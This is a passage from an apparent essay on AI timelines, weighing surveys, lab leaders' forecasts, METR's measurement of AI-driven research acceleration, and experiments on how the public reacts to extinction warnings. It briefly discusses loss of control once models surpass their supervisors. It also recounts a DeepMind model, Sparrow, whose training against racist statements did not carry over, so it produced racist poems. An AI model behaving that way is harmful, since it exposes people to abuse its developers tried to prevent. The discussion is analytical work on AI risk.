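This person might expect superintelligence in about 2066, estimate that the work will take 20 years, and conclude that it can begin in 2046. But that plan has a 50% chance of failing, because superintelligence is as likely to arrive before 2066 as after it. Starting in 2026 lowers the chance of failure to 15%. If being late could mean extinction, even 15% may be far too high, for the reason Price gave in comparing AI with aviation.

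Earlier dates make the problem worse. Alexander estimated in *My AI Opinions* that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. If that is right, a ten-year programme that starts in 2026 will probably finish after AGI arrives, though perhaps before superintelligence does.

The table is based on the assumptions that nobody gets a clearer warning later and that the work takes equally long whenever it begins. Either could be wrong. If researchers could be sure of ten years' notice, they could safely put off a ten-year project until they received it, but not a 20-year one. Waiting might also make the work quicker. If better knowledge and tools had cut a 20-year project to eight years by 2036, researchers who started then would finish in 2044, two years before those who had started in 2026 and kept to the original methods.

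### Whether waiting would help

The economist Robin Hanson thought waiting would help a great deal. His review, *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), disputes the comparison of AI to an approaching asteroid, because astronomers would know what was coming and when. He thought the warning about AI was more like hearing in 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. Someone hearing that could have done little except gather resources and wait to learn more.

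Hanson also objected to how much Russell was asking for. Russell's timeline was about 80 years, but he wanted AI researchers to start replacing machines that pursue fixed objectives with machines that work out what people want. Hanson pointed out that future AI might consist of many specialised services, none with much power to affect the world. Engineers have usually had a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he saw no reason to do otherwise here.

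Events have partly supported Hanson. Few researchers in 2020 foresaw today's systems, as AAAI noted, so detailed rules written then might have fitted them badly. But Hanson also expected people to know a lot more a decade before the danger arrived. If superintelligence is ten years away or less, the time for gathering resources and waiting is over.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who earlier worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, doubts that the most important knowledge will arrive in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 2026), he writes that he thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He uses this rough figure to make the point that several basic disagreements about AI remain unresolved.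 He wants AI development to pause now because he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

In a podcast interview with Reed (2026), Irving said the leading companies plan to train their models to have good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this could work, but all the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways, and he expects a fundamental change when models surpass their supervisors. Developers can try again when an experiment produces a weak model, but they may not be able to after a serious loss of control.

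Irving illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. When they later trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems. This is good evidence that safe behaviour may not carry over to a new kind of task. It is much weaker evidence for a 50% chance of extinction, because the developers could see what had gone wrong. Irving also accepts that newer models may generalise better.

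Irving's current work also gives some reason to doubt the title of his essay. He is chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that uses mathematical models and small experiments to study problems that should appear only in AI above human level. If that research succeeds, people will learn some of the answers before superintelligence exists. In 2024, he told TIME for its profile *Geoffrey Irving* that making AI do what people want was a solvable problem. His concern was that progress was slow while capabilities advanced quickly.

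Irving is saying that *L*, in the calculation above, may be longer than the time left. He told Reed that he expects superintelligence in two or three years, but that it could take 10 to 20. The work can no longer start earlier, so the remaining options are to finish it faster or to delay superintelligence. A pause would delay it, but would gain time only if researchers kept working on safety during the pause.

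### What a false alarm would cost

Sætra and Danaher warn against imagining dangers as well as overlooking them, because preventing an exaggerated risk can do more harm than the risk itself. A pause might delay medical discoveries, for instance. Irving acknowledges that stronger models would be more useful, but told Reed that he was fairly unconcerned about the economy, because people have barely learned to use the models they have. He thought people would keep getting more out of these models even if development stopped for ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption partly supports that view. Others fear that a pause would end the investment boom and be hard to reverse, as wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*.

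Governments can reduce the risk of regulating the wrong technology. Stix and Maas recommend rules that do not depend on AI becoming more capable but would still work if it did. For example, a duty to report serious accidents would apply to almost any AI design, but a limit on the computing power used to train a model could fail once developers learned to build dangerous models with less.

Warnings that name a date can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. After reports of a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, The Irish Times asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension, and noted that the odds of surviving were almost 90%. Even if a 10% forecast is accurate, there is a 90% chance that the date will pass without the predicted event.

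Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If humanity survives, that person should lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%. Many people will not reason this way. Those who remember the forecast as a prediction of doom may treat survival as proof that it was nonsense, and take the next warning less seriously. MacAskill feared that recruiting people by telling them they might die soon would have this effect.

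Russell's argument is less exposed to this problem because it does not predict the year of a disaster. But a warning that no date can disprove also doesn't show when people can stop worrying, so anyone who relies on it should be able to say what evidence would let governments relax. Irving's reasoning suggests one possibility, a strong argument that control methods will keep working after models surpass the people supervising them.

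How much the date matters also depends on the proposal. In *Human Compatible*, Russell approvingly quoted Scott Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both thought a few bright people should start work on the problem and nobody should panic. Paying for a few researchers is cheap and easy to stop, so it can be sensible even if superintelligence is probably 80 years away. An international pause would cost far more, and a government that thought superintelligence was 80 years away would have little reason to impose one now.

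## What forecasts and measurements say about when

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers two similar questions and got answers almost 70 years apart. Some respondents estimated when unaided AI would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. Others estimated when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that nothing disrupted science, the researchers gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116.

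Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Most of the gap between the two dates therefore probably comes from the wording. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, such as translating a page, while "occupation" may bring to mind a surgeon or a plumber at work. Someone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 as the experts' date leaves out the other answer they gave.

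AI Impacts also asked for dates in two ways. Some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and others gave the year by which AI would have a given probability of reaching it. Few people have a settled forecast for a question like this, so their answers to the two versions may be inconsistent.

The answers also changed quickly. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 738 researchers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at around 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of occupations had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. Because the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years in one year, it cannot be precise to within a decade.

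Surveys can also mislead if people with strong views are more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes a large bias less likely, though people with stronger views within each group may still have replied more often. The survey's age is now a bigger problem, because its respondents had not seen any of the systems of 2025 and 2026.

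### Economists, AI company staff and trained forecasters

A more recent survey covers a much shorter period. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each respondent divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

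- slow: AI is a capable assistant, and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day
- moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can
- rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can cut years of research to months or even days

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and the median respondent in each of the five groups expected substantial advances. The moderate scenario falls well short of AGI, so the 61.4% is not an estimate of the chance of AGI. However, the standard for each ability was demanding, since it counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability.

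People disagreed more within groups than between them, so a person's group was a poor guide to what they expected. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect it, not about how fast AI would improve. If AI progressed rapidly, economists expected the American economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050, a rate it has reached before. They were evidently not imagining an intelligence explosion that transforms everything within a few years. Their answers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that powerful AI can arrive well before its effects do.

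Superforecasters have the best claim to general skill at prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project that surveys the same experts repeatedly, explains that most of them earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments and that they stayed accurate for several years. This record is good evidence that they can judge an election or a war a year ahead, but weaker evidence that they can predict when an unprecedented technology will arrive, because tournaments do not test people on questions that take decades to resolve.

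### How one forecast can support two headlines

One person can believe that AGI will probably not arrive before 2035 and that it has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, even though these sound like opposing views. The table shows an invented forecast for the arrival of AGI.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Average chance per year | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
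| 2027–2030 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 4% | 40% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3% | 55% |
| 2041–2050 | 15% | 1.5% | 70% |
| 2051–2075 | 15% | 0.6% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | | |

This forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within four years and a 40% chance of existing by the end of 2035. The median is 2039, the first year by which the chance passes 50%. A sceptic who quotes the median and a campaigner who quotes the 20% chance of early arrival could both be reporting the forecast accurately.

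The most likely single years are 2027 to 2030, each with a 5% chance, even though the median is about a decade away. People have confused *AI 2027*'s most likely year with its median since it appeared. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* described 2027 as the project's most likely year for AI to automate coding. When Kokotajlo announced a later date at the end of 2025, he pointed out that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

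### Dates from the heads of AI laboratories

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. He had told Axios the previous December that it might be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) noted that Hassabis repeated the five-to-ten-year range in January but by late spring was saying 2030, give or take a year. Marcus sided with the January forecast and wrote that AGI would not arrive this decade.

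Hassabis's January definition was also very demanding. It required every cognitive ability people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, so a system would have to produce something like general relativity or a new genre of art. Solving open mathematical problems was not enough. He included physical skills too, and said robotics was still far behind. If he still uses that definition, a forecast of 2028 or 2029 is much bolder than it sounds.

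His colleague Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, uses a lower standard. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" means AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls* reported that in September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with 50% by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI already existed.

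Legg and Hassabis mean different things by AGI, although headlines report both as expecting "AGI by 2028". Legg's date is for minimal AGI, whereas Hassabis's AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's reasoning would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, so they disagree by several years about when the more capable system will arrive.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given some of the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* quotes him as saying in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The average member of an expert panel expected slower progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but says they should be more precise and that this one is unlikely to come true.

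Amodei's earlier forecasts show how people can mistake a modest claim for a prediction of when AGI will arrive. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* objected to another reader's summary of Amodei's views by quoting a 2023 podcast. In it, Amodei said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour, which is a much lower bar than outperforming almost everyone at almost everything.

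### How much faster AI makes AI research

The dates given by lab leaders and surveys are opinions. A direct estimate of whether AI is speeding up its own development, the first step in Good's intelligence explosion, has been available since 5 November 2026, when METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

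METR compared scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years' worth of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI itself. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

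Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reasons METR gave for caution. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Allowing for such uncertainty, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

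The result depends partly on models the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's newest internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

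Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a far larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity differs from the speed of the whole company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and for relying on estimates that people find hard to make accurately.

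Self-reports and experiments can give very different estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, cites a METR study in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of about four times in April 2026. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

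### What share of the research AI can do

AI can take over a large share of research and still speed it up only a little. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would take 75% of the time and go about 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to take over 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast, and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast. The acceleration can be greater if AI also speeds up the projects that people lead.

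By this arithmetic, an intelligence explosion depends on the parts of research that are hardest to automate. One of these may be "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, so people's advantage may not last. That August, however, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The P-Zero result is compatible with their view because its tasks had answers that researchers could verify.

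METR found that AI at Anthropic mostly assists people, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, so OpenAI evidently does not think its current models can do all of a researcher's work.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

AI could speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AGI would take ten more years at the old rate of progress. If AI doubled that rate once, AGI would arrive in five years, which is an important change but not a runaway one. If the rate instead doubled every year, researchers would make two years' worth of progress in the first year and four in the second, then finish halfway through the third at eight times the old rate. Whether the rate keeps rising depends mostly on whether each improvement in AI speeds up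 research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

METR's estimate covers too short a period to answer this. METR found that AI's contribution had been growing, as it would if the process had begun, and saw no evidence that shortages of data, computing power or new algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment. The current rate is also below the threshold for rapid acceleration in METR's (2025) survey of a small group of experts and superforecasters. That threshold was more than three times the historical rate, enough to make as much progress every year as was made from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

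Anthropic's safety policy appears to use a lower threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report as showing that the company had already crossed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### The AI Futures Project's current estimates

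METR's report had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This second, higher milestone is close to AGI as this debate usually uses the term, and in some respects beyond it, because the AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks.

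Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but the project is urging companies and governments to slow it. If they do, the date will pass without a superhuman researcher, but the forecast will not have been wrong.

Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The project's full model gave a median of February 2027 when the researchers kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. The dates are close together, but several of the methods depend on Anthropic data from a few recent months, so an error in that data could affect all of those estimates.

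The full model's earlier forecast is another reason to be careful with it. Less than three months before, even the version with the most aggressive settings, chosen by Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. When something that unlikely happens, the model was probably wrong about something. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not firmly identify it.

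The project's dates had already moved in both directions. Its revision at the end of 2025 put superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the forecasts hardly changed. Team member Brendan Halstead thought the model's figures were too confident and lowered them, giving automated coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

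In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts METR's evidence but draws a weaker conclusion from it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome, though he thinks anyone who gives it a negligible chance is clearly mistaken. He also lists several events a timeline might refer to, including when AI takes over AI research, when people lose the ability to change course, and when everyone is dead. A reader who confuses these events could mistake a forecast that AI will take over AI research next year for a forecast of extinction next year.

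### How people changed their minds

Most well-known changes in forecasts have been towards earlier dates. The most famous came in 2023, when Hinton shortened his estimate from 20–50 years to 20 years or less. In July of that year, Bengio told a US Senate hearing that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away. Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 because of METR's report.

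These changes have altered what people mean by a long timeline. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay called *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that human-level AI in the 2030s had gone from a bold prediction to a cautious one. Marcus, for example, praised Hassabis's forecast of AGI between 2031 and 2036 as the more conservative one.

Agreement on shorter timelines does not prove that the new dates are correct. Researchers read the same news and influence one another, so ten people who shorten their timelines after the same report have not supplied ten independent pieces of evidence. New evidence can also lengthen timelines. Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025, when progress fell behind *AI 2027*, and then earlier again in 2026. Marcus had treated the first change as a defeat for the forecast, but a year later the project estimated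 that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### How good past forecasts were

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Musk wrongly predicted in 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Researchers have also expected some abilities too late. According to a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, experts in 2023 thought AI would be unable to do simple Python programming until 2025, though it probably already could. The acceleration at Anthropic also surprised researchers. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

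Short-range forecasts of test scores have a better record. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later graded the answers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecaster was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The same forecasters' median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks gives that date some support, but a person can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about what scores AI must reach before it can do every cognitive task better than people.

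*AI 2027* has a mixed record for a similar reason. In August 2026 its authors judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed they had described. A discussion at Second Thoughts disputed whether such an average means much, because it combines benchmark scores and data centre construction with the effect that matters most, the speed-up of AI research. In an earlier assessment, the authors found that this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. Revenue had reached 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it.

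Within months, METR's finding moved the estimated research speed-up from well behind the scenario's projection to ahead of it. Some of this change reflects real progress, and some reflects how hard the speed-up is to measure. Forecasts that depend on the speed-up can therefore change by years when a better measurement appears.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Many of the people giving early dates work for companies that would profit if investors believed them. Hassabis and Legg work for Google. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. A company that says its models are rapidly improving themselves is also telling investors that its products will soon be much better. Hassabis has attributed some of his urgency to a different motive, wanting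 governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously. That is a reasonable aim, but it means listeners should not treat his public statements as purely technical estimates.

Commercial interest does not always favour dramatic claims. After seeing private data, METR concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 report on its risks "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish defended the later removal of evidence from METR's own report, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A company may want investors to expect rapid progress while giving competitors and regulators as little detail as possible.

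METR accepts no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, but the companies it examines give it access and free use of their models, and its work would be much harder without that help. The AI Futures Project has no product to sell, but it campaigns for a pause, and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the work on extinction risk, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the industry's claims. The economists in the Karger survey probably had less to gain from any particular date than most of these forecasters, and even they put the chance of slow progress by 2030 below 40%.

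## How the public responds to dates and to warnings of extinction

Tegmark listed the belief that superintelligence is far off among people's excuses for ignoring it, which implies that they might worry more if they expected it sooner. Gebru and other critics feared that warnings of extinction would draw concern away from the harms AI already causes. Researchers have tested both ideas in experiments and found little support for either, although they measured only what people said soon after reading a few short texts.

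### Whether an earlier date makes people worry

Psychologists use the term psychological distance for how remote an event feels. An event can feel remote because it is years away, because it would happen to other people or in another place, or because it seems unlikely. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about remote events in abstract terms and about close ones in concrete detail. Someone going on holiday next year thinks about rest, while someone leaving tomorrow thinks about where the passports are. If the theory applies to AI, a worker who hears that machines will take over in 2060 may think vaguely about progress. One who hears that it will happen in two years may think about the mortgage and want the government to act.

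The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to cause widespread job losses, either in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, received no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the text named occupations ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then said how worried they were, when they expected AI to automate their own job and other people's, and which policies they supported.

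In general, the earlier dates did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read forecasts, people in them were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they did not want different policies. UC Merced's summary is inconsistent about which group became more worried, so the paper's abstract is the better guide. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a moderate difference between dates but not a very small one.

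One possible explanation is that an early date makes a threat seem closer in time but less likely. In March 2024, a person who read that AI would replace teachers and nurses by 2026 may not have believed it. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found each forecast, so this remains a guess. People might find a two-year forecast easier to believe now, after the progress of 2026.

The experiment was about job loss, and people may respond differently to dates for extinction. A worker can prepare for unemployment by saving or retraining, and someone close to retirement can ignore a forecast for 2060. Nobody can privately prepare to survive extinction, so an earlier date might do more to make people want government action. It might also do less, if they think extinction is too unlikely for any date to matter. But Menon and Zhang point out that their result fits wider research showing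 that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily make them support policies against it. This is a reason to doubt that the public will demand action merely because it hears that superintelligence is a few years away.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Experiments can show how concerned people would be about AI's present harms without warnings of extinction, because a control group does not see the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis afterward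 to fit the results.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, another read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential and immediate harms in up to three ways:

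- capability: how likely AI is to cause the harm or be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the harm is within ten years
- impact: how significant the harm would be if it happened

The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, about three would be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold, so the last column uses results corrected for the number of tests.

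| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
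| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also measured capability on a ten-point scale. The effect on that scale was not significant after correction, so it was probably modest.

If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Five of the six changes were increases, though only one was significant. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This is the best evidence in the paper for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June. The May and June results average to a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were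 real.

Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though few people would say a biased hiring system is as bad as human extinction. They may have judged each harm separately instead of comparing them. Ratings like these can show that someone is worried about both problems, but not which one they would deal with first.

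Hoes and Gilardi's title is also stronger than their evidence supports. Their participants read five headlines in one sitting, while many people have been reading such headlines for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the conclusion more carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

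The experiments cannot show whether institutions neglect present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A newspaper reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but funders and legislators have limited money and time, and surveys of the public do not measure how they divide it.

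### What opinion writers discussed after ChatGPT

Newspapers have limited space too, so their opinion pages give some indication of whether one subject displaced another. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the debate and opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics classed 31 of these 74 as centred on short-term risk, 11 on long-term risk and 32 on neither.

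After the release of ChatGPT, the number of pieces on short-term risk grew most, while the number on long-term risk grew more modestly. This suggests that discussion of extinction did not displace discussion of present harms. Politicians and representatives of non-governmental organisations wrote no pieces on long-term risk. Academics wrote most of them, but none of these academics were computer scientists, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces.

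The evidence is limited to opinion pieces in one country, and most of the period studied came before the pause letter. Nobody knows how many articles on present harms editors would have published without the letter. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had also taken a side in the debate, co-writing two of the 74 pieces, including one whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Her colleagues coded both.

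The label "long-term" can also obscure an author's view of timing. Bruinsma and colleagues counted a risk as short-term if it was a concrete, present problem, and as long-term if it was hypothetical or existential. One piece accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that ChatGPT was only a small step from AGI. Bruinsma and colleagues coded it as long-term, although its author evidently thought the danger was close. From the totals alone, a reader might conclude that eleven Swedish writers were worried about the distant future.

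### Which warnings people find persuasive

Campaigners want to know which message is most likely to make people act, and warnings of extinction have done poorly so far. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. With this method, called maximum difference scaling, participants cannot rate every message highly.

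Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another co-author works for Blue State, a campaigning agency. They believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail. But Seismic's survey four months earlier had already identified jobs and children as promising subjects, and the paper recommends campaigning on them. An independent group should repeat the test, ideally with more than three messages per theme, because one badly received message dragged down the average for mental health.

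The method also gives only relative scores, so a message that comes last of six may still persuade many people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than signing a petition or writing to a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues found that even though people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, they rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

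Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. The test did not separate these reasons. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better even though they also raise the prospect of death on a huge scale, so the first reason is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may also have rejected the extinction messages because they did not believe them.

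Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to the threat being "long-term". But a message about extinction also differs from one about jobs in severity, familiarity and plausibility. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need to change only the date in the message, as Menon and Zhang did for jobs.

Older tests cast doubt on the idea that "long-term" makes people less interested. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited work by Rethink Priorities, a research group, on how educated members of the public respond to different terms. They responded best to "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk", and noticeably less well to "existential risk".

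However, people can like a term without becoming more worried. They may have preferred "long-term risk" because it is easier to understand than "existential risk", which some might associate with philosophy. A commenter who replied to MacAskill could not find the results on Rethink Priorities' website and thought the best-performing messages succeeded because they emphasized risk. The tests also took place before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people had an opinion about AI.

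A better test of the label would be to describe the same danger, with the same date and probability, to two groups and call it "long-term" for only one. None of these researchers did that, so the claim that the label itself lowers concern is still unproven.

### When people expect superintelligence

Many people who are unconcerned about superintelligence expect it never to happen, or at least never to get out of control, rather than to happen in the distant future. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. The table shows when respondents expected four developments, with the shorter time periods combined.

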